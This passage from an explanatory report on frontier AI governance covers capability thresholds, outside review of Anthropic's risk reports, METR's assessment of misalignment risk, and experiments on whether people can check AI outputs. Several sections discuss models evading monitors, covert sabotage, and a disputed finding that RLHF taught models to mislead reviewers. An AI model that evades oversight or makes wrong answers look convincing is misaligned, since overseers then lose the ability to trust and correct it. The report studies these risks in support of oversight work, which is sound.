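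Downloadable, or open-weight, models are also not far behind. AISI estimates that they lag by four to seven months in cyber ability, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar lag for GLM-5.3. The gap still matters, since CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged the previous version, GLM-5.2, significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

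This evidence shows that a cutoff set to catch only the leading models would miss some that are already useful to attackers. Hacking ability may still be rising with general ability, since the cheap models have improved at other things too.

### What the common benchmarks leave out

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani et al., 2025) checked how far well-known benchmarks cover the capabilities named in the EU's code of practice. The researchers collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam, and experts labeled 597 of them by the capabilities and behavioral tendencies each one tests. The researchers then compared three AI models' labels with the experts' and used the closest match, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the whole collection. Gemini's agreement with the experts on capabilities was 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

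| Capability in the EU code | Questions |
|---|---|
| Long-horizon planning | 851 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Offensive cyber ability | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

More than 100,000 questions counted as tests of hallucination, largely because a wrong answer to any factual question counted as one.

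The choice of benchmarks explains part of this gap. Prandi and colleagues studied tests that developers commonly report, which left out the confidential evaluations that companies commission from groups such as METR. They also excluded coding and mathematics tests as less relevant to safety, although coding ability matters for hacking and AI research. All six benchmarks consist of written questions, which can hardly test whether a model evades oversight.

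The expert check is also weak for the rarest categories. If only 31 of 194,955 questions concern hacking, a random sample of 597 will usually contain none, so the researchers could probably not tell whether Gemini recognized such questions. The size of the collection is also misleading, because it includes 115,700 questions from MMLU, a test of about 16,000. The researchers apparently counted the training questions distributed with the test.

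A test score may predict an ability even if the test has no questions about it. For example, a general-knowledge test could predict hacking skill quite well if general knowledge and hacking skill rise together. But confirming that a score predicts the ability to evade oversight requires a test of that ability.

Researchers have since filled some of the gaps. ExploitBench and ExploitGym cover hacking. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) divides self-replication into steps, such as retrieving the model's weights, copying files to another machine and starting the copy there. OpenAI has tested whether Astra can evade its monitors. Results like these can improve a decision about a particular danger, but they change a general score only if someone adds them to the index.

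### Staying just below the line

A cutoff gives developers a reason to score slightly below it. If the cutoff is 170, a model that scores 169.5 can be released on schedule while one that scores 170.5 has to wait, although the two are practically the same. To stay under, a developer could test with a small computing budget, put off an upgrade until after the release, or withhold its best results. Epoch AI currently worries that companies publish only their best scores, whereas a cutoff would tempt them to publish their worst. Independent testing helps with both problems.

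Developers may also be able to avoid compute thresholds. In one scenario from *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), a developer fine-tunes an existing model instead of training a new one that would cross the threshold. For example, it could use 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train the original model and 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> to fine-tune it. The total exceeds the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, but the developer would stay below it if regulators counted each step separately. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) classifies ways to sidestep the EU's AI Act. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) suggests that compute thresholds could make companies less willing to release models above them.

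These are scenarios and predictions, not observed cases of a developer keeping a model just below a threshold. Anthropic's August risk report is a much milder case because it concerned only how the company described a result near its cutoff.

Deliberate avoidance of a threshold would be hard to prove. To find people who keep their income under a tax threshold, economists check whether unusually many incomes fall just below it. The same check could work for AI scores, but so few leading models appear each year that a cluster of two or three could easily be chance.

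A general cutoff at least gives companies a commercial reason not to avoid it, because they advertise their general scores and a model held at 169.5 to avoid the cutoff would look worse than its competitors. Few customers would notice a lower score for help with biological weapons. If the developer lowered that score by removing the ability, the threshold would have worked, but if it only weakened the test, the danger would remain.

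### Three ways to use the score

Regulators and companies could use one composite cutoff, a separate cutoff for each danger, or a composite score only to choose which models get the specialized tests. We can compare these options by adding two more invented models to A and B. Model C is a hacking specialist with a cyber score of 178 and a composite of 150. Model D has a composite of 176 and is below the danger level in biology and hacking. It can evade human oversight, but in this example nobody has a test for that.

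| Model | Dangerous ability | Composite cutoff of 172 | Separate cutoffs of 175 | Specialized tests for composites above 165 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Biology | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| B | Hacking | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| C | Hacking | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| D | Evading oversight | Caught | Missed | Tested, but missed |

Lowering the single cutoff to 165 would also flag A and B, but it would require a full review of every model above 165 and would still miss C.

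Separate cutoffs work best wherever a good test exists, and most company policies use them. They also require the most work, because testers have to run every specialized test on every model, even the many that are clearly too weak to be dangerous. If 100 models came out in a year and 15 had composite scores above 165, screening at that score would let testers skip the other 85.

Some companies already screen models this way. Microsoft's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, treats general abilities such as reasoning, planning and software engineering as precursors of dangerous ones. It measures the general abilities with benchmarks and relies on a deeper assessment to determine the level of risk. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google ran its full set of danger tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro because the model had improved "across the board". Those tests led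 to the cyber alert.

Screening by composite score seems the best of the three, provided that some models get the specialized tests whatever their composite score. A model should qualify if its developer trained it specifically for hacking or biology, or if it does well on a short, cheap test in one of those fields. These extra criteria would catch C. METR's template for less advanced developers already combines general scores, specialized scores and a question about training data in this way.

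Model D is harder to catch. Reviewers could treat a very high composite score as a reason to look beyond the fixed tests, even when the model passes all of them. They might find nothing, but they would be examining the models most likely to have abilities nobody has thought to test.

The screening cutoff also has to be well below the best models' scores. At 14 ECI points a year, a lag of four to seven months is about 5 to 8 points. If open-weight models trail by that much in general ability too, a cutoff 14 points (one year) below the leader would include them, but a cutoff 3 points below would not.

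## What reviewers do after a crossing

When a model crosses a threshold, someone has to decide whether work on it continues. OpenAI's leadership makes this decision with advice from an internal group and oversight from a board committee. Anthropic describes its procedure in more detail, including the role of outsiders.

### From the result to the decision

Anthropic makes these decisions through its Risk Reports. Under version 3.4 of its policy, a report goes through five steps:

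1. The company's own specialists assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Colleagues look for gaps and weak methods, and trusted outsiders usually do too.
3. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead.
4. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that appoints some of its directors.
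5. If the report needs outside review, the reviewers receive it within a week of the board, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

The outside reviewers therefore normally start after the executives have decided. Anthropic hopes the reviewers will eventually finish before the board and the Trust consider the report, but leaves open whether the executives would also wait for the review.

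In most cases, only Anthropic's CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer can refuse to go ahead. The board and the Trust have to approve a report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risks other developers already create. Outside reviewers can object publicly but can't stop Anthropic from going ahead.

Crossing the threshold for automated research doesn't by itself oblige Anthropic to stop. The company promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and it can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and its own protections are worse. Neither situation seems to apply now, because the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI are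 roughly tied on the ECI and Anthropic would struggle to verify every competitor's safeguards. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts how Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticized Anthropic for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Dario Amodei, the company's CEO, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic argues in the policy that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace. That may be true, but the change leaves Anthropic free to continue in the situation that would worry reviewers most, a close race in which nobody has strong safeguards.

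### Before training ends, before internal use and before release

The options after a crossing depend on how far the model has got.

| Time of the crossing | What the company can still hold back | What reviewers can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Before training ends | The rest of the training | Forecasts and tests of unfinished versions |
| Before internal use | Access for staff and for automated research | A finished model with no record of use |
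| Before public release | The release, or the riskiest abilities | A finished model and records of its internal use |

When a model crosses a threshold during training, reviewers have the most options but the least evidence. OpenAI was in roughly this position with Astra in August, when it paused the work that didn't meet its new security requirements. METR's template for less advanced developers would involve outsiders even earlier, by requiring a third party to approve the argument for training a larger model.

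Internal use gets less outside attention, although it is where a model would speed up AI research. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or automated research than the models it has already analyzed. Staff may already be using the model when Anthropic makes that determination. The rules on outside review cover only the Risk Reports, which appear every three to six months, so an outsider's comments on an internal model could arrive more than six months after staff began using it.

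Reviews can cover AI systems that have not been launched. The most capable model covered by Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, was "Model 2", which the company used only internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during one month, to judge the risk that such agents could start operating outside the company's control.

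Anthropic publishes its analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. Outsiders may therefore get the analysis and the model at the same time. Under the federal scheme, the government gets 30 days of access first.

### Anthropic's rules for outside review

Anthropic must obtain at least one full outside review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated research. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. At least 200 employees see the full text and can object if they think Anthropic has redacted too much from the public version. The Trust can also request a review of any report.

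Anthropic announced in November that it had met this threshold, but it isn't clear whether that makes an outside review compulsory. The rule applies to models that have crossed the threshold. The announcement rested partly on expected future models, so Anthropic could argue that no existing model has crossed it yet. Its next report is due by mid-February 2027.

Reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous abilities and must understand how such tests can mislead. The reviewing organization, the individual reviewers and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone who works there. Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting its board, and the Trust has to approve them.

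The reviewers see the whole report, except for anything Anthropic has to withhold for legal reasons. Anthropic may divide the sections among several organizations. The reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, whether they disagree with its main claims, and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. They also judge whether the public redactions are reasonable. Their findings are public and can include complaints about how Anthropic treated them, but not confidential details such as a model's size or cost.

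These rules guarantee reviewers access to the report and probably answers to some questions, but not access to the models or the data behind the report. Reviewers can so more easily spot a weak argument than a false premise. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the 186-page document, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and someone who read only its reports would probably have missed it too.

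### METR's review of the misalignment claim

In the August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that claim for METR. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and its feedback led to only minor changes.

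The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

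Anthropic's argument depends heavily on the models being weak. The first of its eight main claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about. If a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Without the first claim, the case would therefore rest largely on the model not being misaligned, which METR thought the report couldn't confidently establish.

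In a hypothetical example, a model has a 2% chance of being able to sabotage research unnoticed, a 10% chance of trying if it can, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards if it tries. The overall risk is 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.1%. If the next model has a 50% chance of having that ability and nothing else changes, the risk is 2.5%, 25 times as high. In practice, the other two numbers might well rise too, because a more capable model is better at evading monitors.

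The doubt about Anthropic's methods weakens the rating in a different way. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and that the company's methods produce a "low" rating 90% of the time when the risk is low. If they also produce a "low" rating 60% of the time when the risk is high, that rating reduces the chance of high risk only from 20% to about 14%. If they did so only 10% of the time when the risk is high, the chance would fall below 3%.

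Reviewers can reasonably rely on a model's weakness while it lasts. In its policy, Anthropic expects early safety arguments to be fairly simple and to depend heavily on limited capabilities, with more evidence about monitoring and the models' behavior as the risk becomes harder to rule out. But a safety conclusion based on weakness holds only until a model gets good enough at acting unnoticed. That point is in effect another capability threshold, and the reviewers should state where it lies.

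Such conclusions can quickly become outdated. The August report covered Anthropic's models as of July 15, and METR's review appeared 97 days later. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they nearly doubled in that time. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings and that the findings lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.

### Four levels of audit

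The same paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | What auditors rely on and can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company, mainly about a particular system | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements, with a broader view of company-wide risks | Recommended as a near-term goal for the leading companies |
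| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across the company's relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Auditors need more access at each level. Depending on the audit, this can include the inner workings of models, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. A company could show its most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or have an AI system summarize it for them.

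METR's October review relied on a single document from the company, so it was probably no higher than AAL-1. METR had eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff for its study of Anthropic's acceleration, so that study was closer to AAL-2, although it covered only one kind of risk.

Anthropic now allows evaluators more access than the October reviewers had. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team was getting "employee-like access" and that the company was also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the METR team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, and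 it decides what falls into those categories.

Deeper access doesn't necessarily mean the public learns more. The lightweight October review had no redactions, while Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in the acceleration study. METR was at least allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

### Delay without insight?

METR published at least five reviews of Anthropic's risk claims between October 2025 and November 2026 and agreed each time that the risk was low or very low. A skeptic could argue that reviews add only cost and delay if their conclusion never changes.

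These reviews can't have caused much delay, because they came too late. METR published its review of Anthropic's February report on May 8, and its reviews of the August report in October and November. A review that had to finish before release would cause more delay. Anthropic allows a week and 30 days, for a total of 37 days, or about 1.4 ECI points of progress at the recent rate.

It is harder to argue that reviews add no insight. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but considered some of the supporting claims weak. METR based its own confidence partly on the model's weeks of public use without an incident. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR also objected to the evidence in the February report, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response. In November, METR questioned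 whether the July models were still below the threshold.

Exposing poor evidence is useful even when a company's conclusion is right, because the company may reach the wrong one next time. Still, there is no public sign that any of these reviews changed a decision about a model.

### Numbers and independence

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. It acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through a program at the research organization RAND, to Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. METR has no authority over Anthropic, which could end the arrangement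 at any time.

METR's published criticism suggests that these ties haven't kept it from being candid. But it has never had to tell Anthropic that a model was too dangerous, so nobody knows how the arrangement would hold up if a finding threatened a major release. Anthropic compares the embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners, but METR can only publish its findings, whereas bank examiners represent a government that can punish the bank.

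*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose many co-authors include three people from METR, proposes requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. It also proposes standard contracts to prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a separate body to oversee auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation.

Independent reviewers would still need to be skilled. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, warned that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. She also pointed out that evaluators who test only a model may miss what the surrounding agent software adds to its abilities.

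Anthropic has promised a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Public funding would address part of Gyges' criticism, but the evaluators would also need a legal right to stay when a company wants them to leave.

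## Testing whether people can check and understand AI outputs

Even a reviewer with full access and legal protection has to be able to judge what a model has produced. Researchers need to test whether the reviewer can tell right outputs from wrong ones, whether the reviewer can explain why a right output is right, and how much effort checking takes compared with producing the output. They need a different test for each because the results can differ widely for the same output.

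### Easy to check, hard to explain

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which are rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. According to the conjecture, if a map's Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from the map, is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the help of Claude Fable.

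In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao calls checking the counterexample "an extremely quick verification". The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, and the map sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0). The map therefore can't be undone, because that output could have come from any of the three points. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, dated their machine-checked proof the same day.

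Finding the map was much harder. For the determinant to be constant, as many as 1,329 other coefficients had to cancel out, but the map consists of only three polynomials with at most 120 coefficients each to adjust. Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

Explaining the map was also harder than checking it. Tao traces the map to the fact that a cubic polynomial with three different roots splits into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, which is why the map sends three points to the same place. But he can confirm one crucial step only by calculation and has no fully satisfying geometric explanation for it. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen explain which terms appear in the map but leave the coefficients as an open problem. Tao's derivation produces an equivalent map, including the coefficients, so these three are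 apparently looking for a different kind of explanation. Anyone who tests for understanding therefore has to decide beforehand what counts as an explanation.

By contrast, clinicians had no trouble understanding AI-drafted clinical notes, but checking a note took more than four times as long as drafting it. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from recorded appointments, reports that a draft for a 15-minute appointment took about a minute to generate. In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit one. Omissions were particularly hard to catch, because the reader has to notice what is missing. Human review still reduced errors. In one study of speech recognition, it cut the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

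### Four experimental designs

Researchers can use four kinds of experiment to measure these things.

| Design | What reviewers do | How experimenters know the truth | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted-error test | Look for faults in outputs | They inserted the faults | Telling right from wrong |
| Sandwiching | Supervise a model that knows more than they do | Experts judge the result | Telling right from wrong without expertise |
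| Comprehension test | Predict, explain or extend a result | They run the new case or study the work in advance | Understanding |
| Timed checking | Judge outputs within a time limit | Experts without a time limit, or more thorough tests | The cost of checking |

### Planted-error tests

Experimenters start with outputs they have good reason to believe are correct. Specialists insert realistic faults into a random selection of them and record where each fault is. Reviewers then get a mixture of sound and faulty outputs without knowing how many are faulty. The experimenters count both the faults that reviewers catch and the sound outputs that they wrongly reject, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every fault.

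Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of faults and wrongly rejects 10% of sound outputs. If 50 out of 1,000 outputs are faulty, the reviewer catches 40 of them, approves the other 10 and rejects 95 sound outputs. About 1.2% of the approved outputs are faulty, down from 5% before the review. If the 80% figure came from a test with 50 planted faults, its standard error would be about 6 percentage points, so a test with a handful of faults would give only a rough estimate of the reviewer's catch rate.

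*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of this kind in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Three other physicians graded the diagnoses without knowing who had received which advice. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

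Only half of the second group's cases contained errors, so the effect on those cases was probably about twice as large, or 28 points. But every physician could consult the AI, so the trial can't separate the harm done by bad advice from the loss of good advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up with 72 physicians, found that scores rose by 7.6 points when physicians also saw estimates of the recommendations' accuracy. These estimates came partly from other AI models.

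Experience only partly protects people from accepting wrong AI outputs. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A real product with that many errors would probably not stay in use for long, and the results can't be used to estimate how often radiologists would miss an error that occurs once in a thousand readings.

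Showing reviewers a model's reasoning may not help them judge its answers. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who saw a biased answer from a model often kept their original diagnosis or did worse, and seeing the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. However, the 95% interval for one odds ratio runs from about 6 to almost 5,900, so the size of the effect is essentially unknown.

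According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, checking worked better in a cardiology trial in which nine general cardiologists assessed 107 patients with suspected heart muscle disease. Randomly assigned cardiologists assessed each patient with and without a language model's help. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that 6.5% of the model's responses contained clinically significant hallucinations, that the cardiologists caught most of them, and that there were fewer errors overall with the model's help. The hallucinations arose naturally, which makes the trial more realistic than one with planted errors. But the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it leaves out any hallucinations they didn't notice.

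### Sandwiching

A planted-error test uses faults that somebody already understands. Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, tests whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. The model's ability lies between that of the participants and that of experts, hence the name. The experiment has four steps:

1. Choose a task on which the model does better than non-experts but worse than experts.
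2. Measure how well the non-experts and the model each do alone.
3. Let the non-experts work with the model in any way they like, but without any help from experts.
4. Have experts judge the results.

These experiments measure how much of the performance gap between non-experts and experts the non-experts close. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran the first one in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), using existing answer keys in place of experts. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions from either MMLU, a general-knowledge test, or QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test. They had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the whole story it was about, which ran to roughly 5,000 words.

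| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone (best method) | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With the model's help, individuals closed 55% of the gap to the experts on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY. They did this by asking the model for single facts, requesting quotations they could look up, and restarting the conversation to see whether it gave the same answer.

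They also became too confident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, which was higher than their accuracy. The group's combined answer reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were right.

Bowman and colleagues also made the task easier than real supervision by revealing the correct answer after each question, which let participants learn which strategies worked. They excluded one of the five participants on each test for scoring too high alone (84% and 89%). The exclusions fit the design, which called for non-experts, but they removed the participants whom the model was least likely to help.

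A person who could always tell when the model was right would do at least as well with its help as the better of the two would alone. Bowman's participants did at least that well, but people usually don't. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did slightly worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, although they beat people working without AI in 85% of the studies.

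*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to software. People with little programming knowledge describe the program they want, an AI system writes it, and experts who took no part in the work evaluate the result. This resembles real supervision more than a multiple-choice exam does, partly because users can't fully specify what they want at the start.

### Comprehension tests

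A reviewer can approve a correct result without understanding it, perhaps because the last ten results were fine. A comprehension test gives the reviewer a task that requires understanding the result.

In a prediction task, the reviewer says what a program will do with a new input, and the tester runs the program to check. In an explanation task, the reviewer says why a step is necessary and what would go wrong without it. In an extension task, the reviewer adapts the result to a slightly different problem. Predictions are the easiest to score and explanations are the hardest, because the tester has to understand the work to judge an explanation of it.

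One of the physics problems in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) would make a good extension task. The solver must adapt a published calculation for a five-dimensional spacetime to four dimensions. Two of the five AI agents tested reused formulas that hold only in five dimensions. A person who had merely followed the published calculation line by line could easily make the same mistake.

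*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers who were learning a new programming library. Those who used AI did worse on tests of conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, and weren't significantly faster on average.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a kind of oral exam for AI companies. Independent expert auditors pick a piece of research, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and study it without telling the team. They call a meeting of up to about 90 minutes, with too little notice for anyone to prepare. Team members may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyze it or answer questions. For every important aspect of the design, the code and the research process, at least one team member must be able to answer questions adequately.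 Nobody has to explain a model's inner workings beyond what the field understands. If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem.

If a company's staff don't understand a share *f* of its projects, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits reveal at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With a quarter of projects affected, 17 audits give a 99% chance. With 5% affected, it takes 90.

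The audits are only a proposal, so nobody knows how many teams would pass. A team could pass with a single member who understands the code, and a team that understands its experiment perfectly may still have drawn the wrong conclusion from it. But the worry behind the proposal is real because, as Bodkin and colleagues point out, a person can supervise and approve output without understanding it. Anthropic reported that 26% of its research and development work in August was work that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the output.

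### Timed checking

A reviewer with enough time can check almost anything by redoing it. To measure how long checking takes, experimenters can randomly assign reviewers to time limits of, say, 3, 10 and 30 minutes, give them comparable outputs and plot their accuracy against time. They can then compare the time reviewers need to reach a given accuracy with the time or money spent producing the output.

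Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used a simpler version with one time limit per task. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge answers about long stories from QuALITY, and gave ten students ten minutes to judge short programs, which the students could run. They took the correct story answers from three to five people who had read without a time limit, and checked the programs with an average of 34 tests per problem. Reviewers in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

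The reviewers judged each model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people would approve of. The model trained on stories had two versions, one rewarded by a model that imitated human verdicts on this task and the other by a model of general human preferences.

| Task | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
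|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 percentage points |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their wrong outputs more convincing. Reviewers had a 58.5% error rate on the story questions, worse than the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers.

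The cause of this result is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, on ICLR Blogposts, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll show that Wen and colleagues' code cut the stories so short during training that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The system that assigned rewards was not given the stories. A model trained this way has little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

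They tested only the version with the general reward and did not repeat the human part of the study. The original verdicts therefore still show that people with a few minutes to check an answer accept many wrong ones, but those verdicts are weak evidence that ordinary training makes this worse.

### When no expert knows the answer

All four designs need a source of correct answers, and experts are becoming a less reliable one. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from specialists, who also supplied the answers. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, for under $3 each on average.

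Astra's score looked lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the human solutions to those problems, and each corrected solution agreed with Astra's. A planted-error test or a sandwiching experiment based on the original human solutions would have counted reviewers' correct judgments as mistakes.

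Correcting an answer key this way is risky, because people recheck only the answers that differ from the model's. If a specialist and Astra had made the same mistake, Astra's answer would have been marked correct. It would be fairer to also recheck a random sample of the matching answers, and to have someone who has seen neither answer solve the disputed problems. A correct final answer also doesn't prove that the reasoning behind it is sound, which is why people read whole proofs in First Proof, a similar challenge in mathematics.

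Experts may also lack the time to find out what is true. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess criticisms that AI systems had made of papers in *Nature* and related journals. A criticism of one paper's code seemed correct to one scientist, who hadn't read all of the code. Another scientist checked two criticisms with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, so those verdicts aren't an independent standard for judging AI. These are individual comments and don't show how common such problems were.

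If no expert knows the answer, experimenters can sometimes test its consequences, as with the three points in the Jacobian counterexample. They can also choose a solution first and build the problem around it. The one physics problem that Astra failed to solve was made this way. Its creator started from an equation and asked for an equation that would produce the resulting curve. But the intended solution involved some play on the wording of the question, so a problem built this way can be unfair as well as hard.

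Two reviewers working independently can also estimate how many faults both have missed, with a method biologists use to count animals. If one finds 20 faults, the other finds 15 and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. They have found 25 different faults between them, so about five remain. The method assumes that all faults are equally easy to find, but both reviewers tend to find the obvious ones and miss the subtle ones, so the true total is probably higher.

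### Twice the code and the same share of reversals

Companies often judge reviewers by what goes wrong after the review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The unit of output was the pull request, a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it takes effect.

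| Measure | Before | April 2026 or latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

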